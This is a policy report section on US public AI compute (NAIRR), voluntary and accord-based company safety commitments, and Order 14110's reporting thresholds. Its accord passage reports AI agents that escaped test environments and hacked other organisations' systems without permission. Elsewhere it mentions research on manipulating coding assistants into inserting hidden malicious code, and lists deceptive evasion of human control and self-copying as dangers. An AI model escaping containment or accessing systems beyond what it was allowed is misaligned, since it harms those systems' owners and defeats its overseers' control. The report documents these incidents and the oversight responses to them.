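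The task force built safeguards into these rules. Every user would take yearly training on privacy and civil rights, based on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Staff would review proposals for their effects on people's rights and quarantine datasets with legal or ethical problems. Reich later worried about giving academics more computing without conditions. These safeguards would have partly addressed that worry, but they mainly covered privacy and discrimination and did not steer researchers toward safety.

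The plan favored serving many users over supporting very large projects. The task force assumed that a typical NAIRR user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing supercomputers. Its initial target was enough computing for 50,000 people to have 1,000 hours each on a machine with four GPUs. The same capacity could instead give 25,000 people those hours and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, a model already more than two years old when the report came out.

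### Was Britain's plan five times greater?

In the Stanford HAI article, Li and Reich claimed that Britain's proposed research cloud was "five times greater" than America's, but they gave no unit or source. The American proposal was almost certainly the task force's $2.6 billion plan, which Li knew firsthand.

In March 2023 an expert panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president, published the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023). The panel wanted an AI Research Resource by that summer and, by 2026, a full "exascale" computer, one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Later that month the government announced about £900 million in funding. In *Conservative British Government Is Seizing the Day on AI* (2023), Russell Wald and Daniel Zhang of Stanford HAI's policy staff compared this sum with the NAIRR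 plan. The British investment was less than half as large in cash, but they found it was "more than three times" as large relative to national income.

Even that comparison overstates Britain's position, because much of an exascale computer's time goes to climate models, physics and other work outside AI. Britain's direct counterpart to the NAIRR was the AI Research Resource. The spring budget contained only £100 million for it, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. Tech Monitor reported that the panel had asked for 3,000 top-quality AI chips for the resource. If the American task force's first target was a yearly figure, as its wording implies, it equals between 22,000 and 27,000 GPUs running around the clock.

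| What is compared | Britain | United States | Britain's as a multiple of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the money | £900 million (about $1.1 billion) | $2.6 billion | 0.4 |
| All the money, as a share of national income | – | – | More than 3 |
| The dedicated AI facility only | £100 million (about $120 million) | $2.6 billion | 0.05 |
| The dedicated AI facility only, as a share of national income | – | – | About 0.4 |
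| AI chips | 3,000 | 22,000 to 27,000 | Between 0.1 and 0.15 |

None of these comes to five. Comparing annual spending as a share of national income raises the ratio from a little over three to roughly five, if the American money is spread over six years and the British over the four from 2023 to 2026. Li and Reich may have done something like this, but nothing in their article suggests it, and the British government had not promised to spend the money in four years. Readers cannot reproduce the claim because it gives no unit, and anyone who took "five times greater" to mean five times the money or computing power would have been badly misled.

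Wald and Zhang's better complaint was that the American funding "has yet to materialize", since a committee had only recommended it, whereas Britain's was in a government budget. They added that Boris Johnson's office had asked HAI about the value of a NAIRR barely two years earlier, so Britain had funded an idea it had partly learned from Stanford.

The gap in commitment grew on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed his order, when Britain tripled the budget of its AI Research Resource to £300 million. The UK government (2023) promised £225 million for Isambard-AI, a computer in Bristol ten times as fast as any the country then had. Computer Weekly reported that ministers have since adopted a plan to expand the resource 20-fold over five years.

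### The pilot of January 2024

Section 5.2 of Order 14110 gave the director of NSF 90 days to launch a NAIRR pilot in line with the task force's recommendations. Other agencies had 45 days to tell the director which of their computers, datasets and staff could contribute. Biden could order this because the agencies already had the equipment and the legal authority to support research, but only Congress could appropriate the $375 million a year that the task force wanted for resources. The task force had put an act of Congress first in its timetable and suggested a pilot to get researchers some computing in the meantime.

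NSF opened the pilot on time in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI (GovExec, 2026). *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, a set of NSF slides (Antypas, 2024), lists donations of cloud credits, software, datasets, training and access to companies' closed models. One cloud company gave a million hours on Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, according to Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is equivalent to running about 114 of the chips continuously for a year.

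CSET researchers estimated that the pilot's first six computing facilities had the combined power of about 5,000 H100s. Meta planned to have 70 times as many, 350,000, by the end of 2024. Even the 5,000 figure overstates what academics could use for AI, because much of the machines' time went to other science. The computing set aside for AI came to about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, enough to train GPT-3.5 once but too little for GPT-4, and NSF had to divide it among many projects.

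Nearly seven-eighths of the capacity came from one government supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close in October 2024. Summit also accepted only projects that needed at least a fifth of the machine, so it was of little use to researchers with small experiments.

The first 35 projects started in May 2024 and included work on deepfake detection and AI safety, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). By spring 2025, researchers had made more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects were under way, according to slides from the NAIRR Pilot team. Some of the other requests may still have been under review, and some were presumably weak. The team also reported that 80% of partners' resources were in use, so a shortage of computing may not explain the whole gap between requests and approved projects. The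 resources partners donate also don't always match what applicants need.

NSF kept the pilot going after Trump revoked Order 14110, which had created it, in January 2025. The revocation ended Biden's instruction to NSF but not the agency's own authority to support research computing. NSF now presents the program as part of Trump's AI policy. By early 2026 it had helped more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors taking part, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

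That review describes five projects that NSF chose to show the program at its best. Two do the kind of checking that Li said universities could not afford. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal, and found that this was a real risk. A team at Northeastern University is building a service that lets outside scientists examine the internal calculations of large language models. Neither project required training a model to rival ChatGPT. They are good evidence that a small amount of public computing can support useful safety research, but they cannot show how much of the program's computing goes to such work.

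### The CREATE AI Act

Only Congress could give the NAIRR a permanent legal basis and its own budget. In July 2023, a month after the Fairmont meeting, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the CREATE AI Act to establish the NAIRR. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, the bill's lead sponsor, argued in a fact sheet that control over the direction of advanced AI had become extremely centralized and that the NAIRR would give researchers free or cheap computing.

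The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024, according to Axios (2024), but that Congress ended before it became law. Sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress, and in June 2026 the committee voted 29 to 0 to send the new version to the full House.

It had apparently not reached a floor vote by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time. Passage would not guarantee funding, because Congress normally creates a program in one law and funds it in another.

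Nobody openly opposes the bill, but it may have been delayed because nobody treats it as urgent. It could also become a bargaining chip. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who offered the committee's main amendment to the bill, has drafted a broader AI bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The broader bill would write the NAIRR into statute and also override many state AI laws, according to Roll Call (2026). A senator who supported both public computing and California's safety rules would then have to choose between them.

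### The program in late 2026

NSF has made the program as permanent as it can without a new law. In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited proposals to run a NAIRR Operations Center, due the following February. A year later NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center, working with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The Texas center's director, Dan Stanzione, had served on the task force with Li.

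The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. That is $7 million a year, less than an eighth of what the task force had budgeted for operations alone. It pays for a website, user support, training and coordination. Its terms exclude buying computers and paying for research directly, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The NAIRR still depends on other federal programs and on donors for computing.

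By September 2026 the program had supported over 800 projects, according to NSF. The task force had hoped to serve 150,000 people. The program's goals have also changed. In 2023, one of the four was to increase the diversity of AI researchers. Bruch's 2026 list replaces that goal with a larger and better-trained workforce, but keeps trust and security.

Industry's spending has grown far faster. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put the largest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion for 2026. At that rate, the companies spend the equivalent of the task force's six-year budget in about a day and a half, and of the new center's five-year award in about half an hour. Even full funding would therefore not have let universities compete with the leading companies on computing scale, but it could have given thousands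 more scientists enough computing to study existing models, train small ones and apply AI in their own fields, roughly as the task force intended.

### Does the program subsidize the companies it was meant to balance?

The NAIRR would buy computing from some of the big companies whose dominance worried Li and Reich. The task force expected agencies to buy time from commercial clouds, and pointed to an existing NSF portal that offers cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. A Google Cloud executive helped write the American plan, and a Google vice president led the British review. Google also published its own proposal, *A policy agenda for building a UK Research Cloud*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, backed the NAIRR in its *Coalition Letter for NAIRR Authorization* (2023). A skeptic could reasonably conclude that a program meant to reduce the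 dominant companies' power would have taxpayers renting computers from them.

This objection is weak as far as money is concerned. The task force wanted at least 18 suppliers of different types and a cap of $200 million on any single award. Even if one cloud company had won the whole $375 million a year, that would have been less than a thousandth of what the industry now spends annually on computing clusters. All six pilot facilities that CSET measured belonged to federal laboratories or academic computing centers.

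Chip makers are harder to avoid because a public supercomputer also needs GPUs, though the task force asked for at least one early machine built without the usual processors. It also expected hardware to take up less than half of a typical large award, with the rest going to staff, power and maintenance.

Corporate influence is a more serious concern. At the Stanford event, Li presented the NAIRR as a way to start reversing the drain of talent from universities to companies, but the task force listed "workforce recruitment pipelines" among the benefits a company might receive for contributing. A scientist who studies a company's model with that company's free credits also has a reason to be careful about what she publishes, and the company can stop giving at any time.

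Public funding is the best remedy for dependence on corporate gifts, because a university that pays for its computing can change suppliers. Congress has left the NAIRR without a budget for computers, making it more dependent on these gifts than the task force intended.

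## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

While Congress considered public computing, the White House asked companies that already had computing power to promise to use it safely. On July 21, 2023, a month after the Fairmont meeting, Biden brought seven of them to Washington and announced eight voluntary commitments. The companies faced no penalty for breaking them. Nine more companies signed over the following year. In September 2026, Trump obtained a shorter set of promises from six companies, five of which had also signed Biden's.

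### The eight commitments and who made them

The seven companies of July 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching the AI features it calls Apple Intelligence. According to the White House, the companies promised to:

1. test their AI systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and for wider harm to society;
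2. share information about risks, and about attempts to get around safeguards, with each other, governments, civil society and academics;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs, from hackers and from their own staff;
4. help outsiders find and report faults in their systems;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to know when AI has made a picture or recording;
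6. publish what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises differ greatly in how burdensome they are. Guarding model weights costs money and slows researchers down, whereas a company might build AI for cancer prevention anyway, for profit or good publicity.

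The White House consulted 20 other governments about the voluntary commitments, including those of Japan, Britain, Kenya and Chile. It said it then planned an executive order and legislation to help America "lead the way in responsible innovation".

### Which models the promises covered

The administration explained the commitments to the public in a fact sheet and set out their terms, which were narrower, in a separate three-page document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) reproduces a scope clause that limited the July commitments to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

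This limit exempted every model already on the market, including GPT-4. The commitments would not have required a company to test a new product built on GPT-4, such as a tutor for small children. Facial recognition, which had led to the wrongful arrests Alondra Nelson described, was also outside the clause because it does not generate anything. The fact sheet did not mention the limit, so its readers would have thought the companies had agreed to test all their AI systems before release.

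The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments covered more models each year as the industry overtook GPT-4. If it means the time of each new release, they bound only a company about to take the lead. The models named as examples favor the first reading, but a company's lawyers could have argued for the second.

Most of the companies that joined in September were well behind OpenAI and Google, and might have gone years without releasing a model covered by the July wording. The White House therefore changed the basis for comparison to the "most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". If Stability AI released an image generator better than its own previous one, the promises now applied, regardless of what its rivals sold. The new wording still suited some signatories poorly, since several mostly build products on other companies' models and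 may have no advanced model of their own.

### How researchers scored the companies

Wang, Huang and their two co-authors turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the White House text. They applied these to all 16 companies, for a total of 480 scores. They used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored press reports and leaks. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model. Two team members scored every item separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

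They split the commitment on testing into three indicators:

- The company's own staff red-team its models.
- Independent experts also do so.
- The tests give significant attention to every danger the White House had named. These were biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; a model's use of tools, including control of physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias.

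Amazon earned one of the three points. It reported that employees red-teamed its models by hand, but Wang and colleagues found no mention of outside testers and no sign that Amazon had tested whether its models could copy themselves or use tools. Adobe earned none. It reported internal tests of its image generator, Firefly, but did not specify which risks they covered. It also offered outside researchers rewards for reporting faults, but the scorers did not consider this an organized program of external testing. Anthropic earned all three points, partly for its work with biosecurity experts. Of the 16 companies, seven earned the point for internal testing, eight for external testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI for covering all the dangers. In total, the companies earned 17 of 48 possible points, or 35%.

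| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Model weight security | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| Outside reporting of faults | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-made content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |

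The companies averaged 53% across all 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. No company received a passing score for helping citizens understand AI.

Model weight security was the weakest area. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a theft could undo much of the work on the other commitments. Wang and colleagues looked for a secure environment for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three, Amazon and Google documented one, and eleven companies documented none. Palantir has no points in the paper's summary but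 full marks in its detailed tables. Full marks would raise the average for weight security from 17% to 23%, but the overall average rounds to 53% either way.

The high score for marking AI-made content is misleading because half the signatories did not make audio or image models, and the scorers gave them the points by default. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, the best result for any commitment. Apple was the only one of the eight to score zero.

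The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the ten other companies. Membership earned companies credit on up to two indicators about sharing information, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gap. The July 2023 signatories also scored higher than the September signatories, 69% to 45%. Signing early probably explains little of this difference, because Inflection, the only July signatory outside the forum, scored 37%, about the same as the weaker members of the September group. The forum's members include the largest and richest developers, which can afford safety teams and staff to document their work.

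### What a zero means

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document from the company good enough to show that it had kept its promise. A company could keep most of the commitments privately and still score zero on them, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

The testing results suggest that this happened. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI passed on external testing but scored zero on internal testing. A company would be unlikely to let outsiders attack a model that its own staff had never tried to break, so these zeros probably reflect gaps in what the companies published.

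Companies also have a good reason to say little about how they protect model weights, since a detailed account of their defenses would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators publicly. A company can state that it has a program against insider threats without explaining how to evade it. Some zeros for weight security also went to companies that train few models and have little to steal.

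If a company promised to publish something and thorough researchers could not find it, the company probably broke its promise, unless its model fell outside the scope clause. The 64% average for the public reporting commitment is therefore more damaging than the 17% for model weights. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which helps sell them, but only five published the results of safety evaluations, and only five published the results of adversarial testing such as red-teaming. Amazon described how it red-teamed its models but not what it found.

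A point can also mean little. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum for safety standards simply because they belonged to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was also doing something that worked against it.

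The scoring required a good deal of judgment. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 76%, but two people marking at random would have agreed on about half, since about half the answers were positive. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, which is plausible. For each score, they published a reason and any source they relied on, so that others can check it.

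### Did the promises change anything?

The study cannot resolve this question because it records what companies had published by one date, with no earlier measurement and no comparison group of similar companies that had not signed. Its automated searches also covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, so a company could have earned points for things it was already doing when it made the promise.

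Some companies clearly received credit for work they had already begun. Adobe, for example, received credit for the Content Authenticity Initiative, a coalition it founded in 2019 to label the origin of digital content. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories scored higher because the commitments were closer to their existing business practices. The White House had met with several of these companies in May and may well have asked for things it knew they would accept.

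Even where a practice was new, companies had reasons besides the voluntary commitments to adopt it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were judged to have met the commitment to share information with the government, because both had signed agreements giving the AI Safety Institute access to their models. The institute existed because of Biden's October 2023 executive order, which therefore deserves at least some of the credit. Customers, investors and European lawmakers were also asking about safety.

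Wang and colleagues recount that the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, reporting for MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signatories what they had done to meet their commitments a year after the July 2023 announcement. All but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less on sharing information and public reporting. But she had to rely on what the companies chose to tell her, and they had no reason to volunteer that a promise had changed nothing.

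### The case for voluntary promises

The strongest argument for the voluntary commitments is that Biden could get them quickly. He secured them 11 weeks after Harris met the chief executives in May, and three months before he signed his executive order on AI. He didn't need a vote in Congress or legal authority over the companies, and he mostly lacked that authority.

Supporters also value flexibility. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary goal and need not focus on avoiding lawsuits. An international company can also follow one set of practices in several countries. In the summer of 2023 nobody knew how best to test a large model for dangerous abilities, so a detailed law might have required methods that soon became useless. Rob Reich later made a similar point about early rules that fit a technology badly.

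Finally, voluntary commitments can serve as an interim measure until laws are passed. The signatories said they intended to keep theirs until regulations on the same issues came into force. Biden's October 2023 executive order added a mandatory reporting rule for developers of the largest models, but Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, and Congress passed no general law on AI safety. The commitments still stand on paper because the companies made them, so a new president could not revoke them.

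The White House commitments also had influence outside Washington. In May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed similar Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Gary Marcus cited the White House commitments when he defended SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. When a company has publicly promised to do something, it has a harder time arguing that a proposed law requiring the same thing is impossible to follow.

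### The case against

Many of the promises were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. The companies committed "generally" to "protecting children", which could mean stopping a model from producing abusive images or keeping young children away from chatbots. They promised to red-team their models but did not say how much. The fact sheet lists sharing information with governments as an unqualified commitment, but in the full terms the companies agreed only to "work toward" it.

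The White House also asked all 16 companies for essentially the same commitments, whether they trained large models or sold business software. Officials had learned from this by 2024, when they obtained separate promises to combat sexual images made without consent. Under those promises, Meta and Microsoft took on different tasks based on the services each ran.

Nobody monitored the results either. The White House did not ask companies to report on their progress, so they could choose whether to assess themselves. Meta counted its public documents about its models as sharing information, though Wang and colleagues thought the promise meant sharing more than what was already public. Salesforce cited its rewards for outsiders who find security faults but did not state that the program included its AI systems. Anthropic did better by publishing a web page that matched each of its promises to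 the actions it had taken, although this was still the company's own account.

The companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers, which might cover a company that falsely claims to have kept a promise, but a company that does nothing and makes no such claim runs much less legal risk. A company that spends heavily on safety also has to compete with others that don't, which is why Tristan Harris had wanted legal liability. Promises can make matters worse if they persuade the public and Congress that someone has dealt with the problem.

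The lack of monitoring is the hardest of these faults to excuse. Biden could not create penalties without Congress, and some vagueness was probably necessary to get seven rivals to sign the same commitments. But he could have asked every company for a public progress report after six months, as Wang and colleagues recommend. That would have required no new law, and the public would have learned something useful if a company refused. Instead, four researchers had to search hundreds of documents more than a year later, and they still could not tell which promises the companies had kept.

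This does not prove that binding rules would have worked better. Wang and colleagues note that there was still little evidence about how well either approach works in practice.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump returned to voluntary promises on September 29, 2026, when he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is his administration's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord has about a page of text and a page of signatures.

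The administration was under pressure to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, to set up four layers of control. First, companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should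 also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies |
| Models covered | New generative models above a set level | Frontier models |
| Internal controls | Testing before release, security for weights | Monitoring in training and use, checked by an internal team |
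| Outsiders' role | Help test models and report faults | Audit the company's controls |
| Board oversight | None | Independent committee of directors |
| Public reporting | Promised | Not among the four layers |
| Enforcement | None | None, though a federal task force follows progress |
| Deadlines | None | December 31, 2026 and January 31, 2027 |

xAI was the only newcomer, and it had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Amazon and Microsoft are missing, though both had signed in July 2023 and finished among the top six in Wang and colleagues' ranking. The shorter list at least avoids asking software companies to guard models they don't have.

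Monitoring during training fills a gap in the 2023 promises, because a commitment to test models before release does not address harm that a model causes during the test. Mascellino reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar testing incidents.

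Unlike the expert red-teamers of 2023, who might find that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, the outside auditors would examine whether the company could have found that problem itself and whether anyone would then have fixed it. Auditing is potentially more useful because it covers dangers that no outside tester thought to look for. However, much depends on the auditor's independence, and each company will hire its own.

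The board committee, which has no equivalent in the 2023 commitments, could also matter. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives have a harder time hiding such warnings from directors who hear directly from the safety team. But directors also have a duty to the company and may be reluctant to delay a profitable model.

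The accord is also much narrower than Biden's list. Its four layers, as Mascellino describes them, include nothing on discrimination, privacy, watermarks or telling the public what a model can do. The auditors report to the board, so outsiders may learn even less from it than from the 2023 commitments.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. It creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually make the measures law. The vice president told reporters that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", Basu reported, while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited him with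 getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned", which is close to Biden's argument for responsible leadership three years earlier.

Unlike Biden, Trump assigned a group of officials to follow up. On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Later that month the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord gives it no penalty to enforce that warning. Trump also has political ties to the people he is supervising. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, The Straits Times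 reported.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, 2026, the task force met the six companies and they agreed on some, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists from a White House statement. (The statement names Musk's SpaceX, whereas the September reports named xAI.) By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

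These dates are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, because in January anyone will be able to ask a company whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no answer. But they don't guarantee that the auditor will accomplish much. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and an auditor who starts on December 31 may wait a month for standards to check against. The companies also haven't agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits.

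## Reporting rules and government testing for the largest AI models

Biden added reporting requirements to the promises he had obtained from AI companies. Section 4 of Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Commerce collected one round of answers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but never finished it. The order's threshold for covered models, 10^26 operations of training compute, outlasted the order because California and New York put it into their own laws. Government testing of new models also continued, under a body that has been renamed twice.

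### Which models the order covered

Biden's term for the models that worried him most was "dual-use foundation model". According to the definition in the Federal Register, such a model learns from broad data, generally without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

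- making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these abilities. This was sensible because users often find ways around safeguards.

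The definition has a practical problem, though. Nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and Biden wanted to hear about models before companies trained them. He therefore set interim thresholds in computing power, which a company has to plan and pay for in advance. They applied until Commerce wrote its own:

- 10^26 operations to train a model;
- 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins;
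- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, a group of machines in one data center joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Engineers usually estimate training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 1.02 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would need 0.96 × 10^26 and fall just short.

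At full capacity, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that make a model reportable. Real training runs lose much of that capacity while chips wait for data from each other. At 40% use, the same run takes about 29 days. The two thresholds therefore fit together well, since the smallest reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month.

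Such a cluster needs roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision used. No university had a cluster close to that size. The NAIRR pilot's entire initial allocation of computing for AI would have supplied about a thirtieth of one training run at the threshold.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. A model with seven billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens reaches it, and the cluster in the previous example could train that model in about 17 minutes at full capacity. Biden evidently thought that a small model of viruses or toxins could be as dangerous as a very large chatbot. A model that small does not have the "tens of billions" of parameters in his definition of a dual-use foundation model, so he covered it only by requiring reports on "any model" above the interim thresholds.

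### What developers had to report

Biden told the Commerce Department to collect three kinds of information from companies that were developing these models or intended to. The companies had to describe their current and planned training activities and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They had to say who owned and held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report their red-teaming results and explain what they had done about any problems they found.

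NIST was supposed to write guidance on how to red-team. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4 did not require companies to run any particular test in the meantime, so a company that had not tested for self-copying could truthfully report that it had no results.

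Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were, even if they trained no models themselves.

The reporting rules required companies to inform the government but did not let Commerce block a training run or a release, even if the test results were alarming. They still went further than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which let a company withhold all its test results from the government.

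### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer could avoid these rules by renting American computers from abroad. Biden therefore told Commerce to propose a second set of rules, for cloud providers. Providers would have to tell the department when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help in cyberattacks, and identify the customer. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report their own customers in the same way, and providers would have to cut off any reseller that refused.

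Biden relied on emergency economic powers to do this, and built on an order Trump signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. Commerce also had to propose rules requiring resellers to verify their customers' identities. The records would include names, means of payment and the internet addresses customers logged in from.

The interim test for foreign training runs covered a model only if the run used more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. So a customer could rent a cluster half that size, run it at 40% of capacity, and train the same model in about 58 days without triggering a report. The rule also could not apply to a developer that owned its computers or rented them from a company outside the United States.

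### What Commerce issued and what it left unfinished

An executive order binds agencies, so Commerce had to impose section 4's reporting requirements on companies. It did so on January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, through a mandatory survey of companies it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Boak (2024) reported the new requirement three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.

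The companies' answers are not public. The Defense Production Act, the statute behind the survey, forbids the government to publish such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense. Commerce also did not say how many companies had replied. It estimated in its proposal for a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. The range is strangely wide for a department that had already surveyed the industry, though a precise number might have revealed confidential information.

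The proposed rule would have required companies to notify Commerce every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any new cluster above the threshold, under way or planned for the next six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to say so for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

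The department also closed some loopholes. It dropped the requirement that a cluster's machines be in one data center, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting them between two buildings, but it raised the network speed threshold for reporting to 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, because a company that counted them as one could have done a training run twice as large without reporting it.

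The timing of notifications remained a weakness. A company that decided on a training run the day after filing a notification could have finished the run before the next notification was due, since a month is long enough to complete a run on a cluster at the threshold.

Commerce expected the companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help the government "keep pace" with AI. The bureau, which also runs export controls, called the January survey a pilot.

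| Measure | Furthest point it reached under Biden |
|---|---|
| Survey of developers | Issued in January 2024 |
| Quarterly reports on models and clusters | Proposed in September 2024 |
| Separate survey of biological models | Promised in the September 2024 proposal |
| Cloud providers' reports on foreign training runs | Proposed in January 2024 |
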